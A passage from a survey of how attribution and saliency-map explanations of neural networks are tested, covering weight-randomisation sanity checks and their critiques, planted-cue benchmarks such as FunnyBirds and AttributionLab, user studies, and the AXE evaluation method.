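where a is 1 for a ReLU unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. Across a plain wall, the pattern of units is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same value. At the edge of the wall the pattern changes, and the edge stands out in the map even if the filter is random.

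### Signs and black pixels

Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After several stages of randomisation, its map still showed the outline of the bird, and its rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

Some of the same researchers had earlier written a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the developers of Integrated Gradients, argued that the apparent lack of sensitivity came from ignoring the signs of the attributions and from counting black pixels. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution whatever the network, and they make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical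 MNIST image.

Suppose a picture has eight black pixels and two white ones, and two networks' explanation maps both give every black pixel 0. One map gives the white pixels 2 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 2. The maps rank the white pixels in opposite orders, yet their rank correlation is 0.98 because of the eight shared zeros.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation on MNIST fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was random, and it stayed there. They attributed the remaining correlation to the fact that Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so both maps contain a copy of the picture. Two sets of random numbers, each multiplied by the same digit, had an average correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs, the correlation between the maps from the trained and scrambled networks fell to zero.

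This argument defends the attribution values well, but people see those values as pictures. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledge this and call for more careful displays. A map that shows only the size of each attribution looks like a digit whether the network is trained or random. If the map shows positive and negative attributions separately, the strokes of an 8 visibly break up as the network is randomised. Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test therefore depends partly on how the software draws the map.

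*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) removed the multiplication from Integrated Gradients to isolate the effect of the copied picture. On Inception, the maps then looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the standard version. On a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the standard version also changed readily. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the attributions over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative values cancelled in the sum, so little of the input's own pattern survived. The same method can therefore look sensitive to the weights on text but not on photographs.

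### When both networks should mark the same thing

Faithful maps of a trained and an untrained network can look alike. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, and a faithful map of either network would mark it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made this objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and suspected that the same thing happens on ImageNet, where one centred object often fills the picture.

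They describe the problem as confounding. The choice of task determines what the trained network learns and also which pictures the tester uses, so an effect of the pictures can pass for a property of the explanation method. Their remedy is to train networks on several tasks that could include the same picture x, and to average the differences:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is an untrained network, and P(t | x) is the probability that picture x came from task t. The original test uses only the natural task, where the difference can be close to zero even if the method is sound.

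Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks on which a trained network has to use something that an untrained one would not single out:

- **Half-erased digits.** They erased half of the digit in about half of the MNIST pictures and trained a network to detect the erasure. On intact digits, the Guided Backpropagation maps for this network and for an untrained one were clearly different.
- **Digits with shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99 per cent accuracy. The maps marked the shape for one network and the digit for the other.
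- **Paired photographs.** They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from another group that included baboon. The right label was always the class from the espresso group. A network fine-tuned on this task reached about 77 per cent accuracy, and its map marked only the espresso. Maps for an untrained network, and for a pretrained one without the fine-tuning, marked both pictures.

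Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on all three tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods.

Their evidence is example maps judged by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. A few clear examples are still enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but they do not help an engineer who has ordinary photographs of single objects and cannot tell the trained network's map from the untrained one's. The espresso result also seems to conflict with the finding that Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same map for a car as for the bicycle beside it. Both results could hold if the method shows which patterns a network detects, whatever class they support. A network fine-tuned to ignore baboons may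 stop detecting them, while a general classifier has to detect both cars and bicycles.

### Why noise scores best

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two tests. On three ImageNet networks, Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients when the researchers scrambled weights, but clearly better when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest. They blamed the weight test, partly because of how SSIM works. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the term

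(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01. If the patches have a covariance of 0.8, the term is 0.80. If they are unrelated, the covariance is 0 and the term is 0.005. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove that, as long as covariance isn't negative, no map can do better than one with zero covariance. They prove the same for rank correlation.

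This matters for real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. A noisy method scores well partly because its noise changes when the model is randomised, and the test cannot distinguish this from a change in what the explanation shows about the network.

Their other argument is that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the network's computation intact. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the upper ones. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, g cannot respond to it either, whether or not g is scrambled. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after the scrambling, which keeps the two maps similar. When Binder and colleagues scrambled every layer of VGG-16 after the twelfth, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish but not the lake.

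Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a neuron with random weights, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that whenever the more active group pushes the neuron's value up, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of pushing it up by more. Scrambling can have still less effect in networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. If scrambling has little effect on a network, a faithful explanation should stay nearly the same.

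Most of the six researchers had also introduced LRP, one of the methods their argument defends, but this does not affect the validity of their proof about noise. Their argument about intact lower layers applies only to partly scrambled networks. It cannot explain why Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation's maps did not change even when every layer was random, because no learned φ remained in those networks.

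Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether scrambling affects the explanation.

### Repaired versions and recent use

Two of Binder's co-authors went on to repair the test with other colleagues. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two new versions. Smooth MPRT (the initials stand for Model Parameter Randomisation Test) averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, so that less of the change comes from noise. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more disordered a map becomes when the whole network is random:

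score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), with ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here e is the original map, ê is the map for the random network, and pᵢ is the share of attributions that fall into the i-th of B equal ranges of values. A higher score is better, assuming that a random network should have a more disordered explanation.

With smoothing, the gradient methods' maps stayed more similar under scrambling, as expected from the argument about noise, while Guided Backpropagation's score hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless smoothing left most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

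Efficient MPRT changed the ranking more. It put Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 result, and no method came first on every task. The test may have replaced a bias towards noisy methods with a bias against them, because noisy maps start closer to the maximum disorder and have less room to rise. The disorder ξ cannot exceed log B, which is 4.6 for B = 100 ranges, so a map that starts at 4.4 can gain at most 5 per cent, while one that starts at 2.3 can double. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad also scored slightly below random attributions, which should come last in any test of explanations.

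Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each version of the test was when they disturbed the pictures or the networks, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original scored 0.52 to 0.69, Smooth MPRT 0.53 to 0.69, and Efficient MPRT 0.55 to 0.74, so the improvement was modest. The explanations from every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree when they randomised the network, and they concluded that all the methods pass a yes-or-no test. A test that counts any change as a pass rejects little besides edge detectors.

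Researchers can also design a method to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies gradient × input and LRP to use the gradients of all the class scores and set some pixels to zero. The modified methods pass both original tests, but the paper claims only that the change "possibly" improves the maps.

The tests are still used regularly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the original procedure as evidence for the maps of a new kind of image classifier, and *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies Efficient MPRT to satellite and aerial images. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends random networks as a control for many other kinds of interpretability research. It argues that a finding about a trained network should stand out from what the same analysis finds in a random one,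 and calls this a low bar. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish.

The choice of similarity measure still affects the verdict. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps from before and after complete scrambling using several similarity measures. Two unrelated maps would have a rank correlation near 0, and their top-ranked tenths would overlap by about 10 per cent.

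| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM (adapted to this network) | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

Of these four methods, Integrated Gradients changed most when measured by cosine similarity and least when measured by the overlap of top-ranked parts. RISE showed the reverse. Cosine similarity stays high when two maps are smooth and mostly positive. For example, the maps (10, 11) and (11, 10) rank their two pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.995. *qZACH-ViT* warns against relying on cosine similarity alone, but describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all its measures, which the overlap figures contradict.

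*Playing the network backward* compares the routes along which a method passes importance back through the network. These routes can differ between a trained and a randomised network even when the resulting maps look alike, because a map shows only where the routes end. Such a difference may show that the method's calculation depends on the weights, but it doesn't help a user who sees only the map.

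*GNN-VIEW* (2026) more directly addresses the problem of maps that copy the input. It explains weather models with Integrated Gradients and compares the trained model's map, the maps of models scrambled with five different random seeds, and the input data with one another. These comparisons should reveal when the trained and scrambled maps resemble each other only because both resemble the input.

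Other users have trouble interpreting the scores. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applies all three versions of the test to Grad-CAM and gets values at or near zero. The paper counts low values as good, which would make these scores excellent, yet it concludes that the tests do not suit Grad-CAM. It also counts low values as good for Efficient MPRT, although Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to score high on that version.

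### When the map should stay the same

An explanation should also stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with a change that has no effect on the network's predictions. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

In their main experiment, Kindermans and colleagues gave one network MNIST pictures with black coded as 0 and white as 1, and gave another the same pictures with black coded as −1 and white as 0. After the first layer, the two networks' calculations are identical. The researchers require the two networks' explanation maps to match, a requirement they call input invariance.

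A network with one pixel shows how a method can fail. Let the first network be f₁ = 2x, where white is 1 and black is 0. The second is then f₂ = 2x + 2, where white is 0 and black is −1. Both networks output 2 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one. But gradient × input assigns 2 to white and 0 to black in the first network, and 0 to white and −2 to black in the second, so its map moves from the white ink to the black background.

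The gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass because they depend on weights and activations that the shift does not change. LRP fails in the version that Kindermans and colleagues tested. Integrated Gradients passes with a black baseline but fails with a baseline of zeros. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a single number, Integrated Gradients failed with every baseline they tried, and the pattern appeared in the map. They could also choose a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

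Integrated Gradients fails with a baseline of zeros because zero means black in one coding and white in the other, so the method compares the digit with two different pictures. If the tester shifts the baseline along with the input, the difference between them stays the same, (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and the maps match. The test therefore shows that users must define a baseline by what it depicts instead of by its numerical values, but it is a less convincing reason to reject the method. Guided Backpropagation's pass is weak evidence in its favour, since an edge detector also ignores a constant change in brightness.

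Stability tests make small changes to the picture itself. Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed alongside infidelity, is the largest change in the map that the tester can find within a small distance r of the input:

max ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

Lower scores are better. Researchers have constructed pictures that change the explanation map almost arbitrarily while the network's output stays the same, so the test addresses a real problem. But a method that returned the same grey square for every picture would get a perfect score of 0.

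The network may also be unstable. If a tiny change to a photograph makes a classifier switch from "car" to "bicycle", a faithful explanation should change too. Restricting the test to changes that do not alter the output does not fully solve this. For example, if a model outputs the larger of two features, its output is 1 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). But a gradient explanation correctly changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because the output depends only on the first feature at the first point and only on the second feature at the second point.

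Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that an explanation's stability depends little on what the network has learned. They measured max-sensitivity, which is lower when explanations are more stable, for Integrated Gradients on Inception. It was 0.29 with the trained weights, 0.45 with most layers randomised, and 0.32 with all layers randomised, so explanations of the fully random network were almost as stable as those of the trained one.

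Using both kinds of test excludes some useless methods that would pass one alone. An edge detector is stable but doesn't depend on the network, while fresh random numbers change with the network but also change on every run. A useless method can still pass all of these tests. Suppose a program doesn't use the picture and fills in the map with random numbers, using the network's weights as the seed. Scrambling the weights or retraining on shuffled labels produces new noise, so the similarity score is as good as it can be. A constant shift alters only the biases, not the weights, so the map stays the same, and small changes to the picture don't affect it.

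Sarpong and Commey call the weight and label randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a fully random one, on pictures where the two must rely on different things, it cannot be explaining what the trained network learned. Among methods whose maps do change, a larger change is not evidence of a better explanation.

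## Planting a known answer in the data or the model

Randomisation shows whether an explanation depends on what a network learned, but not whether it names the right features. To check that, researchers need a case in which they already know which features the model uses. They have built such cases in three ways:

- **Altered data.** They add something to ordinary pictures or texts, such as a watermark, so that it predicts the label, and then train a network on the result. Such data are called semi-synthetic.
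- **Hand-built models.** They set a network's weights themselves, so they know what it computes.
- **Synthetic scenes.** They render pictures from separate parts, so they can remove one part cleanly and see how the output changes.

### Birds in the sky, dogs in the bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in a set of photographs against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified 97 per cent of empty backgrounds correctly, so they took the correct map to be one that assigns all importance to the background and none to the animal. Maps from 13 of the 15 methods they tested had a similarity (SSIM) to this correct map of 0.44 to 0.70, while those from SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. They concluded that attributions can reveal a misleading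 background.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on backgrounds alone and also on animals alone. The 97 per cent therefore shows that the background was enough for the network, but the network may still have used the animal when both were present. A faithful map might well mark the dog, and the benchmark would count this as a mistake. The map that the benchmark treats as correct also has a dog-shaped hole, and a network could recognise the dog from the hole's outline, just as retrained networks in ROAR can learn from the shape of a mask.

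### Making the planted feature necessary

Zhou and colleagues fixed this by destroying the link between the original picture and its label:

1. Take pictures of two similar bird species. Keep each label with probability r and swap it otherwise.
2. Add a manipulation, such as a watermark, to the pictures whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy on new ones.
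4. Compute a map for each test picture and measure how much of the attribution falls in the region that the manipulation can affect.

Without the manipulation, a network's expected accuracy cannot exceed max(r, 1 − r). If r = 0.5, the labels are random and unrelated to the birds. With 200 test pictures, the chance of guessing at least 95 per cent of such labels correctly is below 1 in 10⁴³, so a network that reaches this accuracy must be using the manipulation.

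If sᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, the score is

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole picture.

The region has to include every place where the manipulation could have appeared. If only positive pictures have a watermark in the corner, a network can recognise a negative picture by its empty corner, and a faithful map of that picture would mark the corner.

The researchers used five manipulations: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. A correct map for these networks should have an Attr% close to 100. Of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP), SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in the right region when that region covered 40 per cent of the picture. An evenly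 spread map would have scored 40. No method was consistently close to 100, and the results depended heavily on the type of manipulation.

The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one, so they could mislead a user about why a network gave a negative answer. SHAP also found large watermarks more easily than small ones, but people most need help with cues they can't easily see.

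The researchers also raised r, so that the bird itself helped predict the label. For a perfect classifier, the Shapley value then gives the manipulated region at least 1.5 − r of the total credit, or at least 70 per cent at r = 0.8. SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, but it followed the expected downward trend only for watermarks and not for the other manipulations.

Zhou and colleagues ran a test on text by giving beer reviews random labels. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network learned to classify the reviews with over 97 per cent accuracy. They examined its attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when the network combines the words. Many researchers read these weights as an explanation. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent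 of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 training runs was 10.3 per cent.

Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify using only those, did much better. Nearly all selected the articles almost perfectly. But when the researchers added articles that varied at random in the other half of each review, the models sometimes selected those too, especially the one trained with reinforcement learning.

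Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before relying on it, by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. Their results are good evidence against a method that fails on a cue like the one a user is worried about. A pass is less informative, because the score doesn't measure how the method distributes attribution within the feature's region.

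### Writing the network by hand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *AttributionLab* that designing the data is never enough to establish which features a network uses. They trained a network on pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both mattered for the label. It reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test that expects a map to mark every planted object would reject a faithful map of this network. This is less of a problem for Attr%, because a map that marks only the edge objects still has all its attribution inside the planted region. But checking whether a trained network's map is complete requires knowing which planted features the network uses.

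Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, tested four LSTMs, which are networks that process a sequence one symbol at a time and store information about earlier symbols. Hao set their weights by hand, rather than training them, so that they solved simple tasks perfectly. One checked whether a string had more a's than b's, and another predicted the next closing bracket. The other two checked whether a string contained certain pairs of symbols in order, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. For that pair, both a's and the b in "aacb" matter, and the c does not.

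The two pair-finding networks give the same answer for every string, but one keeps counts and the other moves between a fixed set of states. Hao removed the highest-scoring symbol from each string, recomputed the scores and repeated this until no listed pair remained. The table gives the percentage of the string removed by then, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting network | State network |
|---|---|---|
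| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Removing a symbol always leaves a valid string, so this ablation test avoids unfamiliar inputs. Integrated Gradients was nearly optimal on one network and hardly better than chance on the other. A user of a trained network doesn't know which of these procedures the network resembles, so they can't tell which result to expect. Across all four networks, the only results that fully matched what Hao expected were those of gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the task of comparing a's and b's.

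Some of these failures may come from the way Hao built the networks. To make an LSTM compute exactly, Hao pushed its internal switches close to fully on or off, where gradients almost vanish. On the bracket network, the three gradient-based methods gave every symbol a score of zero. On the network that compared a's and b's, LRP also often gave only zeros to an opening stretch with equal numbers of both. It did so in 22.0 per cent of test strings at a moderate setting of the switches and in 99.8 per cent at an extreme one, although the network was 100 per cent accurate at both. Trained networks may not operate at such extremes, so these failure rates may not apply to them.

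*AttributionLab* uses the same idea for pictures. Its main network has 17 layers and decides which of several preset colours covers the most pixels. To detect a colour with red, green and blue values (R, G, B), it computes

C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2),

where each I is 1 if the pixel has exactly the right value for that component and 0 otherwise. C is therefore 1 only if all three match. The network then counts the matching pixels, so every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, and the background doesn't matter at all. A method passes if its F₁ score, which combines how much of the map is correct with how much of the answer it covers, is at least 0.5.

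Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when Zhang and colleagues gave them the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as the baseline, but failed with pure black, (0, 0, 0), which looks nearly the same to a person. Whether LIME passed depended on the software that divided the picture into segments. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for deep networks, found the right pixels but often confused evidence for a colour with evidence against it.

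Because Zhang and colleagues knew the right answer, they could also test the ablation tests. They ranked the explanation methods by how well each matched the right answer and compared this ranking with those from insertion and deletion. They did this for the plain network and for one with extra units that disturb its output when the input contains an unfamiliar colour, as might happen in a trained network. The table gives each test's rank correlation with the true ranking.

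| Network | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Disturbed by unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 |

The drop in the second row supports the long-standing concern about distribution shift. But distribution shift can't be insertion's only problem, because insertion also did poorly in the first row, where unfamiliar colours had no effect.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. For example, it treats a pixel one shade away from a preset colour as no match, whereas an ordinary classifier tolerates small differences. They present the test as a way to catch bad methods and bad settings, and do not take passing it as proof that a method works on every network.

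### FunnyBirds

Researchers testing a trained network can remove part of an object from a synthetic scene without leaving a hole in the picture. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) contains 50,500 rendered pictures of cartoon birds from 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, chosen from 2,592 possibilities. The training pictures include birds with parts missing, and the network learns to accept every species that fits the remaining parts. When a tester later removes a beak, the network has already been trained on similar pictures.

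Hesse and colleagues measure what they call correctness by removing each part in turn and recording how far the score for the right species falls. They add up the attribution on each part and calculate the rank correlation ρ between these totals and the score drops. The final score is ½ + ½ × the average ρ, so 0.5 means no relationship. They also measure completeness, for instance by keeping only the parts an explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction stays the same. A third measure, contrastivity, tests whether the maps for two different species each mark the parts that the bird shares with that species.

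Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. All of them were weak on correctness, as the methods often found the important areas but ranked them poorly. Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network. The methods ranked differently from one network to another, so a ranking on a single network is not a reliable guide to the others. The highest overall score went to BagNet, a network that scores small patches of a picture separately and combines the results. Hesse and colleagues suggest that it did well because an attribution map can describe such a simple structure accurately.

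Removing parts cleanly does not solve the problem of duplicated evidence, such as when either a bird's tail or its wings would be enough to identify it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats the parts as if the network processed them one at a time, which is generally not true. The low correctness scores may therefore be partly due to the measure. Hesse and colleagues also suggest that a single number for each part may be too simple to describe what the network does.

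### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these experiments, the tester knows where to look, which an engineer inspecting a new model usually doesn't. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. They saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. Some models were sound. Others had learned to rely on misleading backgrounds, had been trained on data with wrong labels, had lost the weights in their top layer, or were given pictures of breeds that weren't in their training data.

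The median ratings for the sound model were 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For the model that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that this model's maps marked the wrong area, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because its predictions were wrong. The maps would have been little help in detecting this fault, because those for a mislabelled training picture looked much the same whether or not the network had learned the wrong label. Adebayo and colleagues point out that participants might rely more on explanations when they can't check the predictions themselves.

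Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cues that the user has no reason to suspect. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog pictures. To check whether each network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class with the cue. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10 per cent of the time for every cue.

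The table gives the SSIM scores for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged picture: map against the tag's true location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged picture: map against the tag's true location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
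| Pictures without a tag: faulty network's map against normal network's map | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods marked the tag when the network was using it (first row), but also when it was not (second row). Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both rows. It tends to mark sharp edges, and a printed tag has many. With only the first row, it would have looked like the best method, even though it was the most likely to raise a false alarm.

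The third row represents a user who has only untagged pictures. A faithful map can't mark a tag that isn't there, so no attribution method could reveal the cue directly. Three of the methods produced rather different maps for the two networks, but an engineer usually has no normal copy of the network to compare against. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

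Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They told only one of two groups about possible misleading cues. One of the methods they tested, TCAV, measures how strongly a network responds to a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". Another ranked the training pictures by their influence on a prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same scale from 1 to 5.

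| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who used TCAV and knew about the possible cues rejected the faulty model. The other explanations seem to have made people somewhat more cautious, since the faulty model got a median of 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation method when the cues are unsuspected, and concludes that some may be effective.

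Planted cues are also easier to find than many natural ones. A tag has sharp edges and a fixed place, while other cues can be more diffuse. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner, which might leave faint traces all over an image. The methods' poor results with blur suggest that tests with tags overstate how well they would reveal such cues. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) also warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world situations, although its proposed remedy is a larger collection of carefully designed planted cues and faulty models.

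### Equally accurate models and AXE

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to comparing explanations with any ideal answer. Their main example is a linear model, y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, for which several benchmarks use the weights (β₁, β₂) as the correct explanation of every prediction. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, this explanation always ranks x₁ as more important. But for the input (1, 10), x₂ contributes 3 to the output and x₁ contributes only 0.7.

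The benchmarks also compare only the order and signs of the importances. An explanation therefore gets the same score whether the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, 0.99 and 0.98, or 0.99 and 0.01, although x₂ hardly matters in the last model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) applies this criticism to models that make nearly the same predictions in different ways, known as a Rashomon set. Someone choosing between such models needs explanations that show how they differ, but scoring them all against the same ideal answer gives high scores to explanations that hide the differences.

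This objection is strong against a fixed answer for each picture, such as an outline drawn around the object, but weaker against an answer that comes from the model itself. A benchmark could compare the sizes of the importances as well as their order, and could multiply each weight by the input. In *AttributionLab*, the answer already depends on both the network and the picture.

The proposed alternative, AXE, needs no ideal answer. It works on tables of data, such as loan applications:

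1. For one row of the table, take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k rows that are most similar on those features, ignoring all the others.
3. Predict the model's output for the original row from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Repeat for every row. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's actual output.

AXE uses only real rows, so a model's behaviour on artificial inputs can't affect the score. This matters because LIME and SHAP query a model on artificial inputs. A dishonest developer can therefore build a model that decides by race or gender for real people but uses a harmless feature on the artificial inputs. LIME and SHAP then attribute the decisions to the harmless feature.

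Rawal and colleagues built ten models of this kind from data on credit and criminal justice. They checked whether each test scored an explanation naming the protected feature above one naming the harmless feature. AXE did so for all ten models. A test that alters the top-ranked feature and measures the change in output failed for three models, and one that alters the low-ranked features failed for seven. On one of the credit models, AXE scored the true explanation 1.00 and the false one 0.68.

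AXE treats the features that best predict the model's output as the important ones, but a feature can predict the output without the model using it. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and everyone in one district has a high income while everyone in another has a low one. An explanation that names the district would score about as well as one that names income. The same weakness could hide discrimination if a harmless-looking feature closely tracked race. The experiments on the ten models did not test this, because the harmless features predicted the output only 68 to 77 per cent of the time.

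Rawal and colleagues justify the assumption with user studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people predict a model's behaviour. By that standard, naming the district is a good explanation for someone who wants to guess the lender's next decision, but it would mislead an applicant who moved house to get a loan.

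## Asking people to predict or correct the model

AXE makes its predictions automatically, but researchers can also show an explanation to people and ask them to predict the model's output. Studies with people use four kinds of task:

- **Rating.** Participants say how good an explanation is, for instance how well it shows the model's reasons. A high rating is evidence of plausibility.
- **Forward simulation.** Participants predict the model's output on a new input. If explanations make them more accurate, the explanations have helped them learn how the model behaves.
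- **Counterfactual simulation.** Participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predict the output after someone edits the input. Better predictions suggest that the explanation conveyed what the output depends on.
- **Aided decisions.** Participants make a decision of their own, such as a diagnosis, with the model's help. Better decisions show that the explanation is useful in practice, whatever the reason.

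Simulatability is how well people do at the two prediction tasks. The tester marks their answers against the model's output, not the truth. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which explains a bird classifier, gives credit to a participant who correctly predicts the model's mistake, even if they could not have named the bird.

### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

A forward simulation test is worthless if the explanation contains the answer. LIME's explanations, for example, include the probability that the model gives its prediction, so anyone who sees one for the test input can read off the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid this and three other problems:

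1. Participants never saw an explanation of the input they had to predict. In the forward test they studied explanations of other examples, and in the counterfactual test the explanation described the input before the edit.
2. Participants first made predictions without explanations. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same items again, so each group had its own baseline.
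3. The model was right on half the items and wrong on the other half, so participants gained nothing by giving the true answer. Likewise, half of the edits changed the model's output.
4. Participants had to answer every item. Some explanations apply to only a few inputs, and would look better than they are if people could skip the rest.

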